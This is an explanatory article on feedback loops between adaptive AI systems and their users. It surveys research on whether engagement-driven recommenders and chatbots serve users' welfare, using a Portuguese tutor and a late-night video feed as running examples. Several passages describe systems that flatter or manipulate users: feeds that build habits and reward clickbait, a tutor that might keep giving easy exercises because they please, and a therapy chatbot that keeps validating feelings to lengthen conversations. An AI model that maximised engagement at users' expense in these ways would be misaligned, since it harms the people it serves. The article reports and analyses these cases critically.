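# Feedback loops between AI systems and their users, and when they benefit or harm users

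## How an AI system and its user shape each other

In a reflexive feedback loop, an AI system's output changes a user's preferences or behaviour, which then become the system's next input or training signal. These loops can arise wherever software adapts to its users. The most studied case is the recommender system, which chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. Social media feeds, suggested videos and product suggestions in online shops all work this way. Chatbots that adapt to their users are a newer case.

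*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) gives that name to the wider process in which people and learning algorithms continuously influence each other. Media and their audiences influenced each other long before AI. Librarians' suggestions shaped what readers came to like, and editors adjusted their coverage to chase ratings. According to the paper, AI has made the process faster and more pervasive, persuasive, traceable and complex. Recommenders run on nearly every online platform and tailor their suggestions to each person. They record what they suggested and what the person then did, and they can retrain on that record with little human oversight.

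A preference here is what a person wants or would choose over something else. Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, watch time, session length, replies and return visits. An approval signal is a user's direct verdict on an output, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, makes much the same distinction between explicit feedback and implicit feedback, which a system derives from behaviour. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in.

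Engagement and users' welfare can diverge even when nobody intends it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour during normal use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is imperfect. For example, if older people read more slowly, a system that uses time on the page to measure satisfaction will overestimate how much they liked an article.

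### The loop, link by link

Two hypothetical people each use an AI system that adapts to them. One is a woman learning Portuguese with a chatbot tutor, and the other is a man watching a feed of short videos in bed.

The system first selects an output. In the typical design that Stray and colleagues describe, the operator starts with a pool of items and removes those that break its rules. A fast algorithm then narrows the pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, usually by combining the predicted probabilities of several responses (a like, a share, a long watch) with other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Many systems then reorder the top items for variety. For the man, this process puts a dashcam video of a car crash at the top of his feed. The tutor writes an exercise on irregular verbs instead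 of drawing one from a pool.

The user responds. The man watches a crash video to the end, and the student gets three out of five irregular verbs wrong and asks why. The system logs the response and updates. It may only add an entry to the user's history, which the same model reads the next time, or it may retrain the model on everyone's recent data. Either way, the man's feed now ranks crash videos higher, and the student's tutor returns to irregular verbs with simpler sentences.

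Exposure then changes the user. After a few weeks, the man reaches for his phone whenever he cannot sleep, and slower videos have started to bore him. The woman can follow a radio programme in Portuguese and enjoys it. Finally, the changed user responds differently to the next output, which starts the cycle again. He skips the travel clips he used to watch, and she asks for news articles instead of drills.

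*From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes such loops as three quantities joined by three causal links, all of which are required. What the user engages with must affect what the system shows, what the system shows must affect what the user thinks (their beliefs, preferences and emotions), and what the user thinks must affect what they engage with. A strictly chronological feed ignores the man's clicks, so the first link is missing. If the crash videos leave his wants and habits unchanged, the second is missing, however repetitive his feed becomes.

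The algorithm controls only the first link. The other two depend on human psychology and on everything else in the user's life, so a designer can weaken the loop but cannot fully control it. Most loops also level off, because people have limited time, friends and family influence them too, and the reordering step may limit how uniform a feed can get. By 2023, researchers had found each link in at least one setting, often with small effects, but they had measured the three quantities too differently to show that the links form a single loop.

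### Learning a taste and changing it

A system can get better at serving a user because its estimate of a fixed taste becomes more accurate or because the taste itself changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates the two formally. In its notation, θ is a user's real interest in an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x is the platform's record of that interest, here the share of past recommendations of that kind that the user clicked on. A "feature" feedback loop changes x, while an "individual" feedback loop changes θ.

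They simulated the feature loop and the individual loop with the same simple recommender, which shows the item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5. In the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on average. Each round of recommendations added accurate information, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared, though nobody's interest had changed. In the individual loop, each user's interest became a weighted average of their old interest and the content the system recommended. Users who started above the threshold saw the item and became more interested in it, while those who started below lost what interest they had. The simulated population moved to the two extremes and stayed there.

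The second simulation assumes the drift, so it cannot show that real feeds polarise anyone. It does show why a platform's data can be hard to interpret. Prediction error can fall either because the estimate has moved toward the user or because the user has moved toward the estimate, and an engineer who watches only the error cannot tell which has happened.

Pagan and colleagues describe other loops that distort the data without changing anyone's taste. A system's decisions can affect which users stay. In a simulation where users left after receiving no recommendation and newcomers were more likely to resemble the majority, a group that started with 504 of 1,000 users ended with 89. Data from such a platform therefore mainly describe the people it suits. Decisions also determine which responses the system observes. If the feed never shows the man a guitar lesson, it collects no evidence on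 whether he would have liked one. A decision can also change the outcome that later serves as training data. For example, a lender that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a default makes that default more likely.

Engineers call a loop reinforcing (or positive) if it amplifies its inputs and balancing (or negative) if it damps them. Either kind can have good or bad results. The tutor's loop is balancing when mistakes lead to easier exercises, which then reduce mistakes. It is reinforcing when new skill leads to harder texts that build more skill, which is presumably what the woman wants.

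A change in a user's tastes also doesn't show whether the feedback loop helps or harms them. Both users now want something they did not want before. The woman learning Portuguese has come to like Portuguese radio, which helps her learn. The man watching videos is short of sleep and wishes in the morning that he had put the phone down. But the same mechanisms could have the opposite outcomes. A tutor that adapts to praise might give her easy exercises for a year, since people tend to enjoy getting things right. A feed that adapts to watch time might lead him from one guitar video to a lifelong hobby.

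### How a chatbot's loop differs

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) compare the feedback loops that social media feeds and chatbots form with their users. A feed tracks clicks, follows and viewing time, whereas a chatbot receives requests, corrections and personal disclosures, and can ask questions to get more of them. A chatbot can also write a new explanation that addresses the objection a user has just raised, while a feed mostly reorders existing material. Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize that these features tighten the loop by bringing observation, adaptation and renewed influence closer together. They present no measurements showing that chatbots therefore change people more than feeds do.

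The feedback loop can work in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each looks like a chatbot "learning" about its user.

The shortest feedback loop occurs within one conversation. The model produces each reply from the text so far, so when a user says she is confused, the next explanation is simpler. This adaptation involves no training, and it does not carry over to a new conversation without memory.

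Stored memory carries the feedback loop from one session to the next. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that people who use a chatbot with memory are responding to a version of it that their own earlier behaviour helped create. By the five hundredth interaction, the chatbot differs in important ways from what it was at the tenth, often without the user noticing. Memory preserves mistakes as well as facts. If an AI tutor has saved a note that a student finds the subjunctive too hard, it may keep avoiding the subjunctive long after she could have managed it.

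The longest feedback route is through retraining, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. This feedback comes from many users together, so each person has only a tiny influence on the model, though it may influence them much more. For example, if a great many learners reward gentle corrections, a later model may gently correct even a learner who would prefer bluntness.

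Some changes in a chatbot come from outside the feedback loop. Fabes and colleagues point out that a company can update the model without notice or put a feature behind a paywall, and a user used to the old behaviour feels the difference despite doing nothing to cause it.

### Which came first, the preference or the exposure

After three months, the man's history holds hundreds of crash videos. Li and colleagues warn that repeated selection may reflect a preference he already had, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. The history alone therefore doesn't show that he liked crash videos before the feed started recommending them.

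Researchers of older media have studied this problem for years using the reinforcing spirals model, which the communication scholar Michael Slater proposed in 2007. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) describes a sequence in which media use influences later attitudes or behaviour, and these in turn influence subsequent media use. The model allows three patterns. In a positive feedback loop, media use and attitudes push each other up for a limited period. In maintenance, they hold each other at a steady level, high or low. In homeostasis, their mutual influence is weak or absent, and small departures from the usual level soon correct themselves. A man who watches the same number of crash videos every week could be in maintenance or homeostasis, and a count of his views would not show which.

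Following people over time helps only if the analysis separates differences between people from changes within one person. In a 2018 study discussed by Thomas and colleagues, Baumgartner and colleagues found that adolescents who used several media at once also had more attention problems. Within individuals, however, neither seemed to cause later changes in the other. Similarly, people who trust mainstream media use them more, but Tsfati, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2025) note in *An asymmetrical reinforcing spiral* that little is known about what causes what, despite the many studies that document the association.

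Recommenders add a complication of their own, which Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, make explicit in a simulation. Each time a simulated user u picks an item at time t, the pick comes from the recommender's list K with probability η, and otherwise from the set C of items the user already has in view. The chance of picking item i is therefore

$$P(i) = \eta\,\frac{R(i)}{\sum_{j \in K} R(j)} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{\hat{R}(i)}{\sum_{j \in C} \hat{R}(j)}$$

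where R is the recommender's score for an item, R̂ is the user's own, and an item missing from a list contributes nothing to that term. A purchase history records i. It does not record which half of the formula i came from. The halves also contaminate each other, since the model fills 40% of C from the user's past purchases, and those include earlier recommendations. An item the recommender supplied in January can reappear in March as the user's own idea.

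Simulations with the model used shopping data from Amazon and listening data from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the runs, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption. But with reliance held fixed, users' consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested, in both datasets. The same run can therefore suggest that recommendations increase or reduce variety, depending on whether the comparison is between users at the end or follows users over time. These users were simulated, and less varied consumption doesn't necessarily mean narrower tastes.

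An induced preference shift is a change in what the user wants that would not have happened without the system. Detecting one requires a baseline, which is how the user's preferences would have developed without the system or under a different one. Baselines are hard to get because, as *Social Physics* (2026) observes, adaptive systems often intervene at scale with no untreated group to compare. Pedreschi and colleagues add that the datasets available to researchers usually include users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them or how often the platform retrained.

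Even if someone did establish that the feed gave the man his taste for crash videos and the tutor gave the woman hers for Portuguese radio, that would not settle whether either of them was better off. There are four main views on this question. On the first, people who keep using a system when they could stop thereby show that it benefits them. On the second, the influence is good for users if they would approve of it after informed and unhurried thought (reflective endorsement). On the third, the loop is beneficial when it helps to meet users' genuine needs, the things a person must have to avoid serious harm or to function well, whether or not the person wants them. On the fourth, a system may not change people's preferences in certain ways, even if they end up content.

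## The view that continued use shows benefit

This view holds that what people keep choosing is the best available evidence of what is good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended it in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms addict and harm children. Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (2026) that he called it a "basic assumption" that people use a valuable thing more because it is useful to them. He also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied that he was not sure what to say to that and didn't think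 it applied.

Lanier's question is the main difficulty for the view, but the view is stronger than that exchange suggests. Its defenders can argue that behaviour is a better guide to what is good for people than anything else a designer has, including surveys and the designer's own opinion, even if people don't always know what is good for them.

### Revealed preference and how systems optimise for it

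Economists use the term revealed preference for a preference inferred from a person's choices, and stated preference for one the person reports when asked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If the woman learning Portuguese opens a news article when her tutor also offers a drill, she reveals a preference for the article over the drill. Her choice doesn't show whether she would have preferred a grammar game that the tutor never offered.

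Discrete-choice models turn such choices into estimates of value. They assign each option a utility and assume that the person picks the option whose utility, plus some random noise, is highest. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to Netflix viewing data and added a term for recommendations to the utility, to separate the value of a title from the effect of recommending it. They had to assume that recommendations were as good as random among users, titles and situations that looked alike in the data.

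A recommender typically combines its predictions of a user's responses in a weighted sum, in which item x receives the score

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$$

where p_i(x) is the predicted probability of one response, such as a click or a save, and w_i is the weight that the operator gives to that response. Behaviour enters twice. The model learns the probabilities from what users did in the past, and the operator adjusts the weights according to what users do next.

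The operator's time horizon makes a large difference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. They may also judge a team's work over six to twelve months, against a group of users who never received the new features, and set company-wide goals such as the number of daily active users. Companies therefore often want retention, meaning that people actively choose to come back, while their ranking models use clicks and watch time. Workshop participants had no consensus on how to weight signals to maximise retention. Experiments have to be large and long, and past data mix the effects of ranking with differences between users.

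### Why trust behaviour over the alternatives

Platforms have abundant data on behaviour, but few users answer surveys or change their settings. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users use any control over ranking other than following accounts. Platforms show survey questions to a small fraction of users and train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between such predictions and real answers. Survey wording also matters, since asking users whether a post angers them can produce quite different answers from asking whether it would anger others. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) criticises revealed preference but grants that it is simple, universally applicable, robust and high-resolution, and that a rival source of information would have to match it.

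Behaviour is also hard for users to fake. Anyone can say in a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one every evening for a year takes a lot of time. Publishers can still exploit engagement. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages and groups for American identity groups. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

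Overriding users' choices can also be paternalistic. A designer who decides that the man watching crash videos should see fewer of them is putting the designer's taste in place of his when he is choosing how to spend his own time. Asking users what they want does not always avoid this. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with survey wording until an innocuous question justifies a more controversial intervention. A designer can accept that people make mistakes and still defer to their choices, because people are entitled to run their own lives or because a stranger at a software company usually knows even less about what is good for them.

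Finally, users can leave a system that serves them badly. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020, semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. If continued use shows benefit, the engagement-ranked feed had been giving these people something they valued. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and the chronological ones usually kept some filters.

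Being able to leave a system protects users only if they can tell a better system from a worse one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this by measuring people's preferences and then having them make choices with help from personalised algorithms. An algorithm that served only the user's interests led people to options with higher expected value. People were willing to pay for better recommendations, but they underestimated how much they would gain. Competition may therefore reward a good algorithm by less than it is worth to its users. Leaving a system is also harder when all of a person's friends stay.

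### Clickbait and the longer horizon

Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that promises more than the item delivers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a feed of honest headlines gets 10 clicks a day from each user and a feed of clickbait gets 12. Each day, a user of the honest feed has a 95% chance of coming back the next day. With clickbait the chance is 93%, because people come to distrust the feed. If c is the number of clicks per day and r the chance of returning, the expected total is

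$$c + cr + cr^2 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

This comes to 200 clicks for the honest feed and about 171 for the clickbait. But after two weeks the clickbait is ahead, by about 109 clicks to 102, and the honest feed overtakes it only on day 24. An operator that tests changes for two weeks would launch the clickbait, and its model would be trained on the extra clicks as evidence that people want more of it. One that waits long enough would drop the clickbait, without anyone having to decide what users ought to read.

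Facebook's records show a similar reversal. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking, and switching off the terms against clickbait and ad farms had the biggest impact. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

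Other work suggests that platforms can serve users better without losing them. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that modest relabelling of signals from content that users merely tolerated improved retention and reduced users' wasted effort. In the theoretical model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), optimising for engagement signals can leave users much worse off, but a platform that recommends several items at once can include riskier, potentially better items among the popular ones and learn what users actually value with little loss of engagement.

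Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, offered a commercial version of the argument at the trial where Zuckerberg testified. He said that decisions that profit the company at the expense of people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. In the formula, however, a longer horizon penalises harm only if the harm lowers r. If clickbait annoyed people but they came back just as often, it would still score higher at every horizon. If a product raises r by forming a habit, a longer horizon favours it even more. Measured by retention, the man who reaches for his phone whenever he cannot sleep counts as a success. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

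### A reading app where use serves the purpose

Continued use is better evidence of benefit when using the product is most of its purpose. Freadom, an app for Indian children aged 3 to 12 who are learning to read in English, consists mainly of short illustrated stories with quizzes. A child who reads more of them plausibly learns more English. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of personalised recommendations in one section of the app. The control group saw stories that editors had picked for each school grade. The treatment group saw the stories with the highest predicted engagement for each child, in the same interface. The engagement measure gave 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it and 0.3 for only opening its description.

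The trial randomised 7,750 children who had already interacted with at least sixty stories. Over two weeks in 2021, 3,023 of them opened the app, and only 525 viewed a story in the section that had changed. Among those who opened the app, engagement rose by 60% in that section (standard error 17 percentage points) and by 14% across the whole app (standard error 7 percentage points). The overall increase means that children did more than switch from one section to another. The absolute increase was small, from an average of 1.89 stories finished in two weeks to 2.25.

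Children who had mostly read less popular stories gained the most, while the estimated effect for the rest was close to zero. We would expect this if the system was serving tastes the children already had, because editors pick stories for a typical child, and children with unusual tastes had to search for stories they liked.

A follow-up paper, *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026), tracked five months of deployment by comparing children on either side of an eligibility threshold. For children who received personalisation during this period, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. But the gains came mostly in a child's first weeks and then diminished, and predicted match quality fell sharply as children used up the stories that suited them best. At least in this app, children seem to have read more when the stories suited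 them better.

Neither result shows that the children learned more English, because the trial did not measure learning. It also could not establish what the children gave up to read, which might have been another phone game or time outdoors. Many children use the app because a parent or teacher tells them to, so the choice was not always their own. Freadom is a favourable case for the view because there is reason, apart from the numbers on use, to think that reading is good for children.

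### Pinterest's long-term rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has tried to optimise directly for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal objective as a sum over time of whether the user comes back, with later returns counting for less. A ranking model cannot easily learn from this objective, because returns are sparse and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to them. The engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a return visit.

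The engineers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. After adjusting for how many Pins a person had seen, the engineers found that clicking on many Pins was associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, although it had looked like a good sign before the adjustment. Saves and long chains of related Pins remained good signs. The engineers turned these findings into three rewards and tested them on 1.5% of the main feed's traffic for three to four weeks. They counted a session as successful if it included at least one action such as a save, a search, a download or a closeup (opening a Pin to see it larger).

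| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, less active users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, less active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Against closeups that users quickly abandon | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| For engagement with unfamiliar kinds of content | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

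The first version of the penalty for abandoned closeups used a one-second threshold for everyone. Overall results on the main feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention trending down among less active users. Further analysis found that the chance of a later save or click rose sharply for closeups of about one second among regular users, but at about half a second among less active users. This suggested that the penalty had treated some of the less active users' real interest as rejection. The engineers lowered the threshold to half a second for this group and retuned the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test, daily and weekly active users trended upward in both groups, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

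This episode supports using retention as a corrective, since retention exposed a mistake that the overall figures had hidden. It also shows how easily a company could miss such a mistake, because regular users generate most of the data and people who leave stop generating any, as in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues where the minority group shrank. Measuring retention protects occasional users only if someone tracks them separately and for long enough.

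The tests provide less evidence about whether users were better off. Wang and colleagues found that people return sooner after longer sessions, but this correlation may arise simply because keen users do both. They call a chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole" and treat going deeper into it as a success, which may be right for someone planning a kitchen but not for someone avoiding sleep. The reward for unfamiliar content raised the share of weekly users who engaged in two or more kinds of use by 0.18%, but the reward is the same whether a Pin about gardening uncovers an existing interest or creates a new one.

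### From choice to preference, and from preference to welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, object to the reasoning behind this view. Researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying that the systems estimate what users prefer and then recommend items that are good for those users. According to Khosrowi and Beck, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. In *Anti-preferences*, the legal scholar Roy Kreitner writes that such reasoning must bridge the gap between choices and preferences and the gap between preferences and welfare. Kreitner accepts preference satisfaction as a workable framework where both gaps are bridged and advises extreme caution elsewhere.

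An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, shows how users' choices can differ from their preferences. When users had to turn on a setting to hide like counts, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The default is unlikely to have changed what so many people wanted, so at least one of these figures must be a poor guide to their preferences.

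Even when people choose deliberately, what they prefer may not be good for them. A nurse may prefer to cover a colleague's night shift, but that does not make the shift good for the nurse. The woman learning Portuguese might prefer a year of easy exercises because she wrongly believes they are teaching her a lot.

The best reply starts by treating choice as fallible evidence. Survey answers and expert judgements also require an inference from something observable to a person's welfare, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them. As for the second gap, Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences, and answers the main objections to it. If that is right, what matters is how well informed users' choices are, and continued use is better informed than a single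 click. Someone who clicks on a headline doesn't yet know what is behind it, whereas someone who has used the same feed for two years knows it very well and can use that knowledge to decide whether to stay.

This reply is strong for clickbait, where experience corrects a false expectation. It is weaker where experience also changes the person. Over those weeks, the man learned what crash videos are like, but he also formed a habit of watching them. His return visits do not show how much he comes back because of what he learned and how much out of habit.

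## The view that benefit is what users endorse on reflection

The man watching crash videos keeps returning to them, but in the morning he wishes he had put the phone down. On this second view, his morning judgement is a better guide to his welfare than his return visits, if he knows the relevant facts and has had time to think. A feedback loop helps a user if the user would approve of its influence when informed and given time to think. The woman learning Portuguese would readily approve, because she set out to learn, knows that the tutor is changing her, and is glad of it.

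On this view, as on the first, the user is the judge of what is good for them. The two views differ on which of the user's responses a designer should trust.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the vocabulary for this view in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of a first-order desire. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that actually produces action, and a second-order volition as the wish that a particular desire be one's will. At midnight the man wants both to watch and to sleep. His will is the desire to watch, but he wants it to be the desire to sleep.

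Frankfurt's best-known examples are the unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wishes that the craving did not move him, and the willing addict, who approves of his craving. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described how people notice their own feelings, approve or disapprove of them, and want to stay as they are or to be different. He thought this capacity also makes people less spontaneous and exposes them to psychological disorders.

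Frankfurt argued that people can act on a desire they approve of and still lack freedom of the will, if their will matches their second-order volition only by chance. The philosopher Scanlon separates the question of what control people need over a desire to be responsible for it from the question of what makes a desire fully their own. The second question matters more for AI systems, because they can give people desires that those people go on to approve of.

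Neither question is about welfare, since a person can identify wholeheartedly with a desire that ruins them. Informed-desire accounts connect desire to welfare. In the version that the philosopher Peter Railton published in 1986, what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they knew all about themselves and their circumstances and reasoned without error. The definition specifies the actual self because a fully informed version of the woman would already speak Portuguese and have no use for lessons, but would want the real woman to take them.

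### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a similar division mathematically. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. A platform that assumes users want whatever they engage with can make the same mistake, even if it cares only about their happiness.

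In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
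- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains v − W per item on average. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, so each further item brings no value and costs W. The user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which adds p/(1−p) items on average. The expected utility U and expected session length L are therefore

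$$U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees the second phase when it decides whether to open the app. If U would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. If no item hooks the impulsive self (p = 0), the average session is 5 items long and the user gains 2.5. At p = 0.5, the average session grows to 6 items, but the gain falls to 1.5. When p is about 0.714, the user sees 7.5 items on average and gains nothing, and at any higher p the user quits.

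If an operator raised p step by step, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero as the user went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only p varies, and that the session is longest exactly where the user's gain has fallen to zero.

### What session length hides

The operator could also have lengthened the sessions by raising q, which means offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The table compares the two methods, with v and W unchanged.

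| Content | p | q | Items per session | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.833 | 6 | 3 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for much longer | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

An operator who sees the average session grow from 5 items to 6 cannot tell whether the user's gain has risen to 3 or fallen to 1.5. More data on session length would not help, because both kinds of content produce the same average.

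The content that hooks people is often content they also enjoy on reflection. Suppose that each item's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user's gain then peaks at about 4.0, when p is roughly 0.55 and the session lasts just over 6 items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.87, where the session lasts almost 12 items and the gain is zero. An operator who pursues engagement therefore also benefits the user until the gain peaks.

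Longer sessions can also leave users worse off when no content is compulsive. Suppose a platform replaces one good instructional video with a padded series, so that q rises to 0.9 but v falls to 1.2. Sessions double to 10 items, but the user's gain falls from 2.5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to users' benefit if very little of the content is compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, though it can be a good guide under other conditions too.

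Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference is p/(1−p), so an operator can calculate p from it. But an operator shouldn't simply minimise this unwanted time, since people who never open the app have none. Satisfaction surveys after each session can also help, because as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater than p.

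The model partly supports the first view. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit, a user who keeps coming back gains something on average, or at least loses nothing. But the gain may be close to zero even when a different feed would have provided much more. Even this limited support depends on the reflective self deciding whether to open the app. The man reaches for his phone out of habit, so he may keep returning to a feed that leaves him worse off.

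People's judgements on reflection may also deserve less authority than this view gives them. Someone who grew up believing that novels are a waste of time might condemn an evening of reading that they enjoyed and that did no harm. A defender can fairly answer that an informed judgement would take the enjoyment into account, but then asking people the next morning may not be enough to establish whether they benefited.

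### Can the reflective self steer?

If users could steer a system towards what they want on reflection, designers would have less need to work it out for them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people try to steer. The study recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. In two five-minute sessions, participants could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences between groups came from what participants believed about the algorithm.

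Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about how it learned. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second only 6.4. Although the second group's instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes, it gave 3.0 fewer of them on average than the third group. This suggests that participants were acting on their own idea of how the algorithm worked and not just following a hint.

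Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. Compared with the rest, they gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to get better recommendations later.

Many participants described doing similar things in everyday life. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, browsed privately or kept several accounts. Cen and colleagues estimate that about 47% of participants clearly steer their own recommendations. This figure is rough because they had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and its results varied widely.

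Steering is another reason to be careful with engagement data. If likes rise after a platform changes its algorithm, users may be happier with their recommendations, or they may be less happy and working harder to correct them. The experiment doesn't show whether steering gets people better recommendations. It is also about planning rather than self-control, since a person with no inner conflict might still withhold a like to avoid a feed full of one band.

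Steering an algorithm is harder for users whose impulses conflict with their reflective preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such a user as having a reflective self, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive self, which determines for how long. Of the model's two kinds of content, kind a is more tempting and holds everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more out of kind b. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and it uses each response to infer which type of user it is serving.

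A user who prefers *b* to *a* must turn down *a* often enough that offering *b* keeps her longer on average. If *a* holds her for twenty minutes and *b* for ten, she has to accept *a* less than half the time. Each time she refuses *a*, she gives up something she values.

Other users make this harder. If enough of them favour a, the algorithm starts by showing her a whatever she does, and her best strategy is either to refuse it every time or to accept it every time. Refusing is worthwhile only if

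$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

where r is the reward she gets from each kind of content and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much she values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The left side is roughly the number of steps she plans ahead. If b is worth 10 to her and a is worth 8, she has to plan more than 5 steps ahead. If a is worth 9, she needs more than 10. A user who plans less far ahead accepts a every time, and Shirali describes her as having been aligned to the algorithm's objective.

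A small design change, such as adding a button that signals disinterest, can help. Suppose the effort of pressing it subtracts 1 from the user's reward. With rewards of 10 and 8 and the same viewing times, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can make her preference clear while still watching some of a. But the button helps only if users press it, and few use the ranking controls that platforms already offer.

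Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating a person's feelings may get longer conversations while delaying progress. The person can decline to use it that way, but has to give up some comfort now for a benefit that may be weeks away.

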